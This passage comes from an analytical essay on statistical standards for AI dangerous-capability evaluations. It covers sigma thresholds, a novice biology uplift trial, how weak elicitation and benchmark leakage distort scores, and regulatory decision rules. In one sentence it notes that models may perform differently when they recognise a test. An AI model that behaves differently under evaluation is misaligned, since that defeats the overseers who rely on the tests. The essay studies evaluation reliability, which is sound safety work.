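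Stopping early can't shorten a test that requires 299 attempts without a success, because fewer attempts would leave more than a 5 percent chance of clearing a dangerous model. It can shorten tests that allow some successes. For example, testers could stop a 2,500-attempt test after about 1,650 attempts if the model hadn't succeeded once, with about the same error rates.

Clearing a model of several capabilities requires more evidence for each. If a developer tests for ten capabilities at 95 percent confidence and the model has all of them, there is a 40 percent chance that the developer will wrongly rule out at least one. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi develop two corrections for absence claims. One of them, the Bonferroni correction, would raise the number of clean attempts needed to rule out a 1 percent rate from 299 to 528 for each capability, which is still far fewer than 5 sigma requires.

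### The trial of 153 novices

Testing people is harder than testing a model on its own. The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues best shows how much a negative result can establish. They randomly assigned 76 novices to use only the internet and 77 to use the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters. Nobody had more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience, and everyone took a four-hour course in using AI models before random assignment.

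The participants worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions. They had a fully equipped laboratory but no instructions, so they had to work out which methods and materials to use. The main measure of success was completing three tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a harmless virus. The staff who judged the results didn't know which group each sample came from.

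Four of the 77 novices with AI models (5.2 percent) completed all three tasks, compared with five of the 76 without them (6.6 percent). The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with AI reducing the novices' success rate by about three quarters or more than doubling it.

The table shows roughly how many sigma the result lies below what would be expected with various amounts of uplift, using the kind of test behind that interval. A one-sided 95 percent standard, like the one physicists use for exclusions, requires 1.6 sigma.

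| True effect of the models on the success rate | Distance of the result below it | Ruled out at 95 percent? | Ruled out at 5 sigma? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubles it | 1.5 sigma | No | No |
| Triples it | 2.2 sigma | Yes | No |
| Multiplies it by 5 | 3.3 sigma | Yes | No |
| Multiplies it by 10 | 5.0 sigma | Yes | Borderline |

The last row is the least reliable because only nine people succeeded and the test's approximations break down so far from the data. *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, by Active Site, the nonprofit that ran the trial, is consistent with the table. It reports "some confidence there was not a large effect" and says that a more precise answer would require more people.

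The limit also depends on how a developer measures uplift. In percentage points, the 95 percent interval runs from a fall of 9.9 to a rise of 6.9. Adding 6.9 points to the internet group's 6.6 percent gives 13.5 percent, about double. The interval for the ratio extends beyond that because the internet group's true success rate might be lower than 6.6 percent. A rise from 4 to 10 percent, for instance, is 6 points but multiplies the rate by 2.5. A developer could therefore declare the capability absent if its threshold was a rise of 8 points, but not if it was a doubling.

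Hong and colleagues designed the trial to detect uplift and did not set a margin for ruling it out. They expected the models to raise the success rate from 18.8 to 40.4 percent, and calculated that about 75 people in each group would give them a 90 percent chance of detecting that rise. The tasks were much harder than they expected. With so few people succeeding, the trial had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a rise from 6.6 to about 12 percent, and a 73 percent chance of detecting a rise to about 17 percent.

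There were also signs that the models helped. The group with AI did better on four of the trial's five tasks and was ahead at 21 of the 22 tracked steps. In that group, 69 percent grew cells successfully, compared with 55 percent in the other group, and they did so about six days sooner. A statistical model combining all five tasks estimated the uplift on a typical task at 1.42 times, with a 95 percent range of 0.74 to 2.62, and gave an 85.5 percent probability that the effect was positive. The models probably did help, but by less than a factor of three, so the main result was not proof of no effect.

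Whether a threefold limit is low enough depends on what an uplift of that size would do outside the laboratory. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked forecasters and biology experts about the risk of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion of damage. The median forecast was 0.3 percent. It rose to 0.7 percent when they imagined a future trial in which 25 percent of participants succeeded with AI and 5 percent without it.

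If AI caused that whole increase and an outbreak cost $1 trillion, the expected damage would be about $4 billion in that one year. Vaccaro and colleagues give a fivefold uplift as an example of the smallest effect that matters for safety, but this may therefore be too large. Hong and colleagues' result rules out a fivefold uplift at 3 sigma but not at 5. After the forecasters learned the result, their median risk estimate fell only from 0.3 to 0.2 percent, which seems reasonable because the trial did not rule out a twofold uplift.

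The laboratory result applies only to this kind of task and to models from mid-2025. Participants used models such as OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, and GPT-5 became available only in the last weeks. On biology problems at a computer, Zhang and colleagues found an uplift of 4.16 times, which is above the range consistent with the laboratory result. Hong and colleagues warn against using their findings to estimate the worst that frontier models could do. The models in their trial are now more than a year old, and a developer can't use the trial to clear a new one.

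Repeating the trial at the same size would not settle much either. Parry and colleagues' forecasters expected 7 percent of the AI group to succeed in a 2026 trial and 11 percent in 2030. A trial with about 76 people in each group could hardly distinguish either figure from the internet group's 6.6 percent.

If 6 percent of people succeed with or without a model, a trial needs about 194 people in each group to rule out a rise of 6 points, roughly a doubling, at 95 percent confidence with 80 percent power. With the same power, it needs 462 per group at 3 sigma and 1,069 at 5 sigma. A laboratory testing people at the rate of the 2025 trial would need more than two years to test the 2,138 people required at 5 sigma.

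### Can AI developers borrow the physicists' 95 percent?

Physicists accept 95 percent confidence for exclusions because a later experiment can correct a mistake. Lyons's *Bayes and Frequentism* (2013) reports Glen Cowan's remark that if you are 95 percent sure your car keys aren't in the kitchen, you should start looking somewhere else. This is good advice because being wrong about the keys does no harm. Being 95 percent sure that the kitchen has no gas leak is not enough to justify lighting the stove, because a mistake could cause an explosion.

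Suppose a developer cleared models at 95 percent confidence and retested them six months later with new data. Of the models exactly at the danger line, only one in 400 would pass both tests, but one in 20 would pass the first and be available for six months without the safeguards it needed.

Under the expected-cost rule, the evidence a developer should require depends on how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. Suppose the prior odds are even, and a model either succeeds in 1 percent of attempts or never succeeds. After 299 clean attempts, the chance that it is dangerous is still about 5 percent. If a miss is 100 times as bad as a false alarm, that is too high, and the developer should require 459 clean attempts. If a miss is 10,000 times as bad, the developer should require 917, and if it is a million times as bad, 1,375. The 1,499 attempts needed for 5 sigma would be right if a miss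 were about 3.5 million times as bad.

That is an extreme ratio, but a 5-sigma bar for declaring a capability absent mainly takes computing time, provided that the test is automated and testers allow enough successes for acceptable models to pass. People who disagree about whether a miss is 100 or a million times as bad as a false alarm can run 1,499 attempts and satisfy everyone within about a day. A 5-sigma bar for declaring a capability present, by contrast, leaves dangerous models without safeguards.

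With human trials, a developer usually can't show that a capability is absent at 5 sigma before the model is out of date, and may struggle to do so even at 95 percent confidence. Lowering the standard until a small trial can clear the model would only hide the uncertainty. The developer can instead leave the capability undetermined and keep the safeguards on, as Anthropic did with Claude Opus 4. The developer can then reserve declarations of absence for models that also fail much easier tests, such as answering the biology questions a novice would need to ask.

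## What if the test itself is biased?

All the calculations so far assume that a model does as well in the test as it would for a determined attacker. If it does worse in the test, a developer could run 1,499 attempts without a success and still be wrong about what the model can do.

Suppose a model can complete 30 percent of a set of dangerous tasks when someone uses it skilfully, and the developer's danger line is 20 percent. The testers write poor instructions and cut each attempt short, so the model succeeds in only 15 percent of 2,000 trials. If its success rate in this test were really 20 percent, the usual size of chance variation would be

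$$\sqrt{\frac{0.2\times 0.8}{2{,}000}}\approx 0.009$$

The measured result is therefore 5.6 sigma below the danger line. The developer could declare the capability absent even under a 5-sigma rule, although the model's actual capability is well above the line.

Under these test conditions, the model's success rate is almost certainly below 20 percent. But sigma measures only chance variation, so it can't show that the conditions were poor, and more trials make the wrong conclusion look more certain. A score of 15 percent would be 1.8 sigma below the 20 percent threshold with 200 trials and about 18 sigma below it with 20,000, but the score would be 15 points too low in both cases.

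Cousins suggests that physicists ask how large a systematic error would have to be to change the conclusion, and the same question is useful here. An error of about half a percentage point would bring this result down to 5 sigma, and an error of 5 points would put the model on the danger line. Errors in tests of AI models are often much larger than that.

### How much ability can a weak test hide?

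Elicitation means drawing out the best performance a model can give. One simple way to do this is to let the model work longer. Most tests stop a model after a fixed number of tokens, the short pieces of text it reads and writes. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) raised that limit for six leading models on five tests.

| Test | Typical limit, in tokens | Raised limit | Average gain |
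|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro (programming) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points |

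A developer can't correct for this by adding the same number of points to every score, because the gain ranges from almost nothing to 12 points. McFadyen and colleagues also counted a task as solved if any of the model's answers was right. That scoring method suits a hacker, who can see whether a break-in has worked, but it may overstate the help to a novice who can't tell which of several laboratory protocols is correct.

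The effect is large in hacking tests. *More compute, more capability*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, measures the length of a task by how long a skilled person would need to do it. It estimates that the best models have an 80 percent success rate on tasks of about 2 hours when limited to 2.5 million tokens, and on tasks of about 14 hours when limited to 50 million. If a developer set its danger threshold at eight hours, these models would fall below it with the lower token limit and above it with the higher one.

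No model that AISI tested completed its simulated 32-step attack on a company network with a budget below 30 million tokens. Even if a model often completes the attack with a larger budget, a tester who stopped every attempt at 10 million tokens could easily record 1,499 failures in a row, enough to rule out a 1 percent success rate at 5 sigma. In an earlier study of simulated attacks, AISI found that raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59 percent and required no particular technical sophistication, so an attacker wouldn't need special skill to do the same.

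The choice of scaffold can matter even more. In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) ran five models with three scaffolds on general office-style tasks such as searching the web and reading files. On the harder tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 scored up to 28 points higher with one scaffold than with another. That gap excludes attempts spoiled by a software fault, and it falls to 14 points if they count as failures. The simplest scaffold also had different tools, which may explain part of the gap. The cause hardly matters to a developer, because an attacker can change the tools too.

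Stronger models turned out to depend more on their scaffolds, the opposite of what Starace had predicted. McFadyen and colleagues likewise found that newer models tend to make better use of large token budgets. A test that developers leave unchanged from year to year may therefore underestimate each new model by more than the last.

Starace also cites a 2025 estimate by Pimpale and colleagues that Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 33 percent of the problems in a programming test with little elicitation and 62 percent with a lot, which is close to the doubling in the example of 15 and 30 percent.

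Fine-tuning, which means training a model further on examples of the task, can produce the largest gains. In *Beyond Semantic Accuracy* (2026), models had to judge how dangerous it was when someone repeated a safety-critical instruction back incorrectly. Several models with public weights assigned the right level of risk 24 to 38 percent of the time before fine-tuning and 91 to 94 percent afterwards. Some of that gain probably came from learning how the test defines each level, not from an ability the models already had. But anyone who downloads a model's weights can fine-tune it, so a developer that plans to publish the weights has to count the abilities fine-tuning adds as well as those it reveals.

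Elicitation also improves after release, as users share better prompts and tools. The Frontier Model Forum therefore describes treating test results as valid only for a limited time. Models may also perform differently when they recognise a test, and repeating the test won't remove that error either.

### A high bar can add to the error

In physics, an overlooked error often creates a false signal, as OPERA's loose cable did. A 5-sigma bar gives crude protection because only a fairly large error can push a result past it.

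Poor elicitation hides a capability, and a high bar for declaring it present makes that error worse. Suppose the testers improve their instructions and the model with a true rate of 30 percent now succeeds in 22 percent of 2,000 trials. This is 2.2 sigma above the danger line of 20 percent, so a developer with a 2-sigma bar would declare the capability present. A 5-sigma bar would require a score of about 24.5 percent, which the model misses because weak elicitation has lowered its score by 8 points.

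A high bar for declaring a capability absent at least gives some protection against weak elicitation. With 2,000 trials, a 95 percent standard would clear models that score below about 18.5 percent, while a 5-sigma standard would clear only those below about 15.5 percent. The stricter standard would therefore not clear a model on the danger line even if poor elicitation had lowered its score by 4 points. But this protection depends on the sample size. With 20,000 trials, the 5-sigma cut-off rises to 18.6 percent and most of the protection disappears, although the elicitation is no better. An allowance for weak elicitation should depend on how weak the elicitation might be, not on the number of trials.

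### Errors that exaggerate ability

Some errors resemble the physicists' false signals. If a test's answers have leaked into a model's training data, the model can recall them without being able to solve the problems. Suppose a model would normally succeed at 15 percent of the tasks. If it has memorised the answers to 8 percent of them, it will score about 22 percent, which is 2 sigma above the danger line in 2,000 trials, and a 5-sigma bar would prevent a false alarm. If it has memorised 12 percent, it will score about 25 percent, which is 5.8 sigma above the line and exceeds the bar, causing a false alarm.

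Real leaks can be far larger. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) examined four base models, which have not yet had the training that turns them into assistants. After answering a test question, some of them wrote out other questions from the same test that they had not been shown, along with the correct answers. When every leaked question counted as wrong, the average score of Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base across 20 tests fell from 85.2 to 68.6, taking it from first to last among the four. On HumanEval, a programming test, its score fell from 100 percent to 3.7. The model could probably have solved some of those problems without having seen them, so its real ability lies between the two figures. DeepSeek's model lost only 1.5 points on average.

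A model can also do well on a familiar test without memorising the answers. In the same study, two finished models scored 13 and 16 points lower on slightly altered versions of 89 programming tasks. This suggests that their developers had trained them too closely on the originals, unless the changes also made the tasks harder.

Replacing a leaky test may not help either. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* recommended that developers switch from that programming test to SWE-Bench Pro. OpenAI later withdrew the advice. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30 percent of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks are faulty. Some reject correct solutions because they check for details that the instructions never mention, while others accept incomplete solutions. The best model passed 80 percent of the tasks,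 so it must have passed at least about a third of the faulty ones. OpenAI uses test scores in decisions under its Preparedness Framework, so faults like these could affect a verdict on a dangerous capability.

A test can also be easier than the job it represents. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four open-source maintainers reviewed 296 code changes written by AI models from 2024 and 2025. All but a few of the changes had passed SWE-bench Verified's automatic tests. The maintainers would have rejected about half of those that passed, even after METR allowed for how often they reject good human work. On average, the automatic scores were 24 points too high by the maintainers' standard, a gap of about 9 sigma, which chance can't explain.

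METR notes that the models had only one try and received no feedback, so better elicitation might have closed part of the gap. The same score can therefore overstate how useful a model's work is now and understate what the model could do with more help, and a developer can't assume that the two errors cancel out.

### How clustering shrinks 5 sigma to 2.7

Groups of similar questions, which weaken a clean record, also make a sigma level look higher than it is. The survey statistician Leslie Kish described the correction in 1965, as *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) explains. With $m$ questions in each group and a correlation of $\rho$ within it,

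$$z_{\text{corrected}}=\frac{z}{\sqrt{1+(m-1)\rho}}$$

The quantity under the square root is the design effect. In the earlier example of 25 questions per group and a correlation of 0.1, it is 3.4, and its square root is 1.84. A result that seemed to be 5 sigma is then 2.7 sigma, which chance would produce about once in 300 tries.

Writing more questions of the same kinds adds little information. If the 2,000 trials came from 80 groups of similar questions, they would be equivalent to about 588 independent trials. Expanding each group to 250 questions would raise the total to 20,000 trials, but these would be equivalent to only about 772 independent ones.

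The effect varies widely between real tests. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, measured it on three tests, including DROP, which has 9,622 questions about 588 passages. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) gives figures for comparing closely ranked models on MMLU-Pro, which has about 12,000 questions in 14 subjects. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026) describes a test of industrial maintenance with about 45 questions based on each rule. The last column shows how many sigma remain of an apparent 5 sigma in each case.

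| Test | Source of the similarity | Chance variation, compared with the simple formula | An apparent 5 sigma becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| RACE-H | Questions about the same passage | 1.1 times as large | 4.5 sigma |
| MMLU-Pro, typical pair of models | Questions on the same subject | 1.4 times | 3.6 sigma |
| MGSM | One question in several languages | 1.9 times | 2.7 sigma |
| DROP | Questions about the same passage | 3.1 times | 1.6 sigma |
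| MMLU-Pro, most affected pair | Questions on the same subject | 5.6 times | 0.9 sigma |
| DiagnosticIQ | Questions based on the same rule | 6.3 times | 0.8 sigma |

Repeated grading causes the same problem. Testers may ask an AI model to grade each answer several times, but *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) found that on one test, ten ratings of the same item carried no more information than one or two independent ratings.

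Unlike poor elicitation, clustering is fairly easy to correct. A developer that recorded which questions belong together already has the data it needs to estimate the correlation. A rule that specified 5 sigma without requiring this correction would reward developers for padding their tests with near-copies.

### When a tiny difference reaches 5 sigma

A large test can make a small difference highly significant. If two models each answer 10,000 independent questions and get about half of them right, a gap of 3.5 percentage points between them reaches 5 sigma. Miller recommends comparing models question by question when both have taken the same test, because some of the chance variation cancels out. If their results have a correlation of 0.5, a gap of 2.5 points reaches 5 sigma.

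Developers often compare a new model with an older one already judged safe. A 5-sigma improvement of 3.5 points would be good evidence that the new model scores higher, but the importance of that improvement depends on how far the older model was from the danger threshold. If the older model was 30 points below the threshold, the developer can probably ignore the improvement, but if it was 3 points below, the new model may have crossed it.

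The improvement may not come from the model. A gap of 3.5 points is an eighth of the largest difference Starace found between scaffolds. If the developer tested the old model with last year's tools and the new one with this year's, it could measure a 5-sigma improvement between two equally capable models.

### From a test score to real harm

A capability threshold concerns harm in the world, and a test score is only indirect evidence of that. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (Gekker, Segal and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a test of whether a model can discover unknown weaknesses in software. If the weakness appears in the model's training data, the model may remember how to exploit it. A model with internet access may find a published description. Cutting off the internet prevents that but makes the test less realistic, because real attackers have internet access. Each version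 measures a slightly different skill, and a more precise score wouldn't show which skill matters.

The biology trial by Hong and colleagues found a wide gap between models' test scores and their usefulness to novices. Leading models outperformed experts on written tests of biological knowledge and troubleshooting, yet novices who used them in the laboratory were not significantly more successful than those without them. Written tests don't measure manual skill, or whether a beginner can get a good answer from a model or recognise a bad one. Over the eight weeks, the novices with AI became less convinced that it was helping them, and both groups rated YouTube as their most useful resource.

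The right amount of elicitation therefore depends on which users the threshold describes. Expert testers may get help from a model that a novice never would, and a trial with novices doesn't measure how much the model would help a skilled team. The trial was also easier than a real attack in one respect, because an attacker would have to find equipment and materials without being caught. But an attacker could also combine several models with different strengths, which developers miss when they test one model at a time.

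*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* shows mathematically that a test in which a model gives no harmful answers sets no upper limit on how often it will cause harm in use, unless someone assumes that the test resembles that use. Kaur found that the prompts in two popular safety tests were about three times as similar to one another as they were to 9,089 real user queries. Those queries came from ordinary users, and she knows of no large public collection of real attacks to compare the tests with. Developers therefore have to rely on expert judgment to relate test results to real use. The Frontier Model Forum reports no consensus on how to turn even the most realistic simulations into estimates of real-world risk, so nobody can yet attach a sigma level to that step.

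## What rule could labs and regulators write down?

The European Union's code of practice for AI, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act all call for developers to set thresholds for dangerous capabilities. None of them sets a sigma level, or any other number, for how sure a developer must be that a model is above or below a threshold. Developers and regulators could fill that gap in several ways, and they could require different standards of proof for different precautions.

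### What the law requires now

The EU's code comes closest to a standard of proof. It is voluntary, but developers of the most advanced models can use it to meet their obligations under the EU's AI Act. Developers that sign the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the part of the code on large-scale risks, promise to go ahead with a model only if they have determined its risks are acceptable. Otherwise they must take steps such as restricting the model or adding safeguards, and then assess it again. This puts the burden of proof on whoever believes the model is safe.

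Signatories must define risk tiers in terms of measurable capabilities and leave a safety margin. The margin has to allow for weak elicitation, the accuracy of similar assessments in the past, later improvements to the model, and safeguards that fail. The only guidance on its size is that it must be "appropriate for the systemic risk". A signatory may describe a risk with a label such as "moderate", or with ranges for its probability and for the damage in euros. Statistical significance and power appear only in the glossary, among many examples of how a developer might show that its tests are sound.

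CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that developers set their own limit on acceptable risk but must set it in advance, so they can't relax it just before a release. They can still revise their frameworks between releases if they record what they changed and why.

The American laws are less demanding. California and New York require identical safety frameworks, according to a law firm's summary, Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. Both laws require large developers to describe how they define and assess their own thresholds for "catastrophic risk" (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025; New York State Legislature, *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*). This means a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in one incident.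 In *SB 53* (2025), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection told legislators that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards for these disclosures". Legislators had also dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030.

New York sets a standard of proof for reporting safety incidents, though not for judging capabilities. A developer must report an incident within 72 hours of learning facts "sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that it has occurred. This standard is far weaker than 5 sigma, which makes sense because a mistaken report does little harm.

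New York can also fine a large developer that doesn't follow its own framework up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. This gives developers a reason to leave numbers out of their frameworks. A developer that wrote in a sigma level would risk a fine for ignoring it, but if it had promised only "holistic judgment", a violation would be much harder to prove.

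A regulator could remove that incentive by setting the numbers itself. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives a new state office the power to make rules (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). Any number in a regulation would need regular revision. The experts who led the drafting of the EU's chapter suggested reviewing it about every two years, with emergency updates in exceptional cases.

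### Weak evidence for cheap steps, strong evidence for costly ones

Suppose missing a dangerous capability does 1,000 units of harm, using filters unnecessarily does 1, and pausing development unnecessarily does 100. By the expected-cost rule, filters are worthwhile when the probability of danger is above 1/1,001, or about 0.1 percent, and a pause is worthwhile above 100/1,100, or about 9 percent. Under a two-stage rule, the developer would switch on the filters when the probability passes about 0.1 percent, look for better evidence while they run, and pause only if the probability passes about 9 percent.

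The 9 percent figure compares a pause with doing nothing. Once the filters are on, a pause prevents only the harm that would get past them. If the filters let through a fraction $r$ of the harm, and a pause would prevent all of it, pausing is the cheaper choice when

$$p>\frac{C_{\text{pause}}-C_{\text{filters}}}{C_{\text{pause}}-C_{\text{filters}}+r\,C_{\text{miss}}}$$

The table applies this to the earlier trial with 77 people in each group.

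| Share of the harm that filters stop | Pause if the probability of danger is above | Result that justifies a pause at even prior odds | Result that justifies a pause at prior odds of 1 to 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9 percent | 0.3 sigma | 3.1 sigma |
| 50 percent | 17 percent | 0.6 sigma | 3.4 sigma |
| 90 percent | 50 percent | 1.2 sigma | 4.0 sigma |
| 99 percent | 91 percent | 2.2 sigma | 4.9 sigma |

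The last figure is close to the physicists' 5-sigma standard. A bar that high can be right for a very costly step if the capability was unlikely beforehand and a cheap safeguard already stops nearly all the harm. But the same developer should switch on the filters at about 1.3 sigma.

A developer that wants to demand strong evidence before pausing therefore has to show that its filters work. It shouldn't assume that they stop 99 percent of the harm, given that Anthropic overlooked a gap in its own filters for eleven months. A developer that publishes a model's weights can't rely on filters, because users can remove them. It has to choose between releasing the model and holding it back.

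Astronomers already use different probability thresholds for different responses to asteroids. The International Asteroid Warning Network issues a warning when an object more than about 10 metres across has over a 1 percent chance of hitting Earth. Its partner group of space agencies recommends that governments start planning for an impact on the ground only when the chance is above 10 percent, the object is larger than 20 metres and the impact is less than 20 years away. In January 2025 an asteroid called 2024 YR4 passed the 1 percent mark, and the network issued a warning. The estimate rose to about 3 percent in February and then fell almost to zero as telescopes tracked the object. The warning cost little, and nobody had to prepare for an impact. However, astronomers can calculate these probabilities from well-understood orbits, while an AI developer has to rely partly on judgment.

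The EU's code has two stages of testing but doesn't set two standards of proof. At set points during a model's development and use, signatories run quick tests that need few resources, then carry out a fuller assessment if the results warrant it.

### Comparing four rules on the same trial

Suppose developers test 1,000 harmless models and 10 dangerous ones with the 77-person trial. The costs are the same as before, and the filters stop 90 percent of the harm. The developers could follow any of four rules:

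- They take no precaution until the evidence of danger reaches 5 sigma.
- They work out a separate bar for each threat from its stated costs and prior odds. In this case they would switch on the filters above 0.4 sigma.
- They presume danger and keep the filters on unless a trial rules it out with a safety margin. If a 15-point rise in the success rate is dangerous, they might have to rule out a rise of 7.5 points at 95 percent confidence. That takes a result below about −0.4 sigma.
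- They use two stages, with filters above 0.4 sigma and a pause above 3.1.

| Rule | Harmless models with needless precautions | Dangerous models with no precautions | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed 5 sigma | Almost none | 99.4 percent | 9,940 |
| Separate bar for each threat (filters only) | 36 percent | 1.7 percent | 1,500 |
| Presumption of danger (filters only) | 65 percent | 0.2 percent | 1,670 |
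| Two stages | 36 percent (0.1 percent paused) | 1.7 percent | 1,330 |
| Filters on every model, with no trial | 100 percent | None | 2,000 |

The two-stage rule has the lowest expected loss because it pauses 28 percent of the dangerous models and hardly any of the harmless ones. The presumption of danger has a higher expected loss, but developers can apply it without agreeing on prior odds or how bad a disaster would be. They only need to agree on how much uplift is dangerous and how wide the margin should be. If dangerous models are more common than they thought, the presumption still misses only 0.2 percent of them.

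### Which rules are easy to check and hard to bend?

An auditor can quickly check a result against a fixed sigma level, but a precise limit doesn't guarantee an honest test. Volkswagen manipulated emissions tests of its diesel cars even though the limits were precise. An AI developer bound by a 5-sigma rule could avoid most alarms without cheating, simply by running small trials.

Under a presumption of danger, a small trial works against the developer. With 20 people in each group, a harmless model would have about a 16 percent chance of clearing the bar described above. The chance rises to 35 percent with 77 people in each group and 90 percent with 421. A developer that wants to remove the filters therefore has a reason to pay for a larger trial. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* favours a similar approach, in which developers have to show that their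 models are safe.

The developer would still benefit from poor elicitation, because a model that does badly in the test is easier to clear, and the safety margin is there to guard against this. In the earlier example, a 5-sigma rule cleared a dangerous model because weak elicitation had cut its score to 15 percent in 2,000 trials. A 95 percent rule with a margin of 5 points would not clear it, because that rule requires a score below 13.7 percent. With 20,000 trials the cut-off rises only to 14.6 percent, so the margin protects almost as well with more data, whereas a margin measured in sigmas shrinks as trials are added.

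Developers will want narrow margins, so they should have to justify the width they choose. Larger token budgets raised some scores by about 12 points on average, so a developer that tests with a small budget should allow for at least that much. The EU's code requires signatories to give the European AI Office details of their margins and the conditions under which their safety case would no longer hold.

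A separate bar for each threat is harder to audit, because the auditor has to judge the costs and prior odds behind it. Regulators in other industries avoid some of this difficulty by setting the acceptable risk themselves. American aviation guidance allows a failure that would seriously burden the crew up to about once in 100,000 flight hours, but one that would destroy the aircraft only about once in a billion. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's goal is that a nuclear plant should add no more than 0.1 percent to its neighbours' risk of dying in an accident. These figures limit the risk but don't set a standard of proof. Nobody can test an aircraft for a billion hours before approving it, so engineers calculate the risk from the reliability of its parts.

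Anterola and colleagues want something similar for AI, with a minimum threshold for every company and a shared way to measure it. Companies often use tests that outsiders can't check, so one company can act on weaker evidence than its rivals while claiming to keep similar promises. Anterola and colleagues' method produced a figure for cyberattacks but not for biological weapons, so a regulator could use stated costs for cyber threats and presume danger from biological ones.

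A two-stage rule is weakest between the stages, when a developer could leave low-cost filters on and keep "gathering evidence" indefinitely without running the trial that might force it to pause. The rule needs a deadline for better evidence and a stated consequence for missing it.

### Writing the decision down before the test

All four rules work better if the developer records how it will decide before it sees any data. Otherwise it can look at a disappointing result and then exclude awkward participants, choose a different measure of success, or widen its definition of an acceptable risk. For the 77-person trial, a developer might register these commitments:

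- The trial will use a named version of the model, without its usual safeguards, and will have 77 people in each group.
- Success means completing all the tasks, as judged by graders who don't know which group a participant was in.
- The filters will stay on unless the result is below −0.4 sigma.
- Development will pause if the result is above 3.1 sigma.
- After any result in between, the filters will stay on and a larger trial will begin within 60 days. If it doesn't, development will pause.

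Public registration could reveal dangerous details, such as which steps in making a weapon the developer considers hardest. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that national AI safety institutes run a secure register. Independent experts would review the methods before a trial began, and only approved people could read the plans.

AI changes quickly, which is a good reason not to fix the tests for years and is Anthropic's reason for not naming them in its policy. A developer could still register each test a week before it starts.

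The developer should also report the results in enough detail for others to check them. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a reporting standard for chemical and biological benchmarks, developed with 23 experts from government, companies, universities and civil society. A developer that follows STREAM states which results would "rule in" or "rule out" a dangerous capability, how many times it ran the test, and how uncertain the scores are. It also explains what evidence would overturn its conclusions, and states whether it registered this beforehand, how long staff had to interpret the results before release, and whether they disagreed about them.

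Where publishing the details would be dangerous, McCaslin and colleagues recommend giving them to an independent body and printing that body's statement in the report. Their standard covers only the quality of the reporting, so a developer could fully comply while reporting a useless test. But readers would then have enough information to see that the test was useless.

### Keeping the developer's hopes out of the analysis

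A registered plan can't anticipate every dropout or equipment failure, so someone will still have to decide which data to keep. Particle physicists often deal with this by hiding the part of the data where a signal would appear until they have settled on their methods. In an uplift trial, an outsider could label the groups A and B, and the analysts would make all their decisions about missing or doubtful data before learning which group had the model.

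Blinding protects against wishful thinking but not against a company that chooses an easy test or keeps the results to itself. Preventing those problems requires outside evaluators. The EU's code generally requires them, and they must have no financial or management ties to the developer. If the developer searches early and finds nobody qualified, it can go ahead without them but must allow for the extra uncertainty when it judges the risk.

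In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) discusses loss of control, the risk that people will no longer be able to direct or stop AI systems. She thinks that talk of auditors verifying companies' claims about this risk puts "the cart before the horse", because the claims are too vague to confirm or refute. She argues that the field first needs far more evidence, from both the companies and outside investigators.

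Cotra wants investigators to publish as much of that evidence as they can. Other companies could then copy methods that work, and scientists with no stake in faster development could help set the standards. Readers could also judge the evaluators, which would make it harder for a company to hire friendly ones. She acknowledges that there are limits to what investigators can publish. When METR investigated a security incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, it published its methods but not its prompts or code.

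Her objection is strong for loss of control, where nobody has a settled way to measure the danger. It is weaker for biology and hacking, where testers can at least count how often people or models succeed. Regulators could set statistical rules for those tests now. For loss of control, they could start by requiring developers to publish their evidence.

### Testing every checkpoint without piling up false alarms

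Developers test successive checkpoints of a model during training. An ordinary p-value doesn't account for this repeated testing, because it is valid only if the developer fixes the amount of data in advance.

E-values avoid this problem. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026) describes an e-value as the winnings of someone who bets against the null hypothesis in a game that is fair if that hypothesis is true. Formally, it is a quantity that is never negative and averages at most 1 when the null hypothesis is true. A gambler who starts with one dollar in a fair game has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20 dollars, however long the game lasts. A developer can therefore check as often as it likes and raise the alarm when the e-value reaches 20, with at most a 5 percent chance of a false alarm over the whole series of checks.

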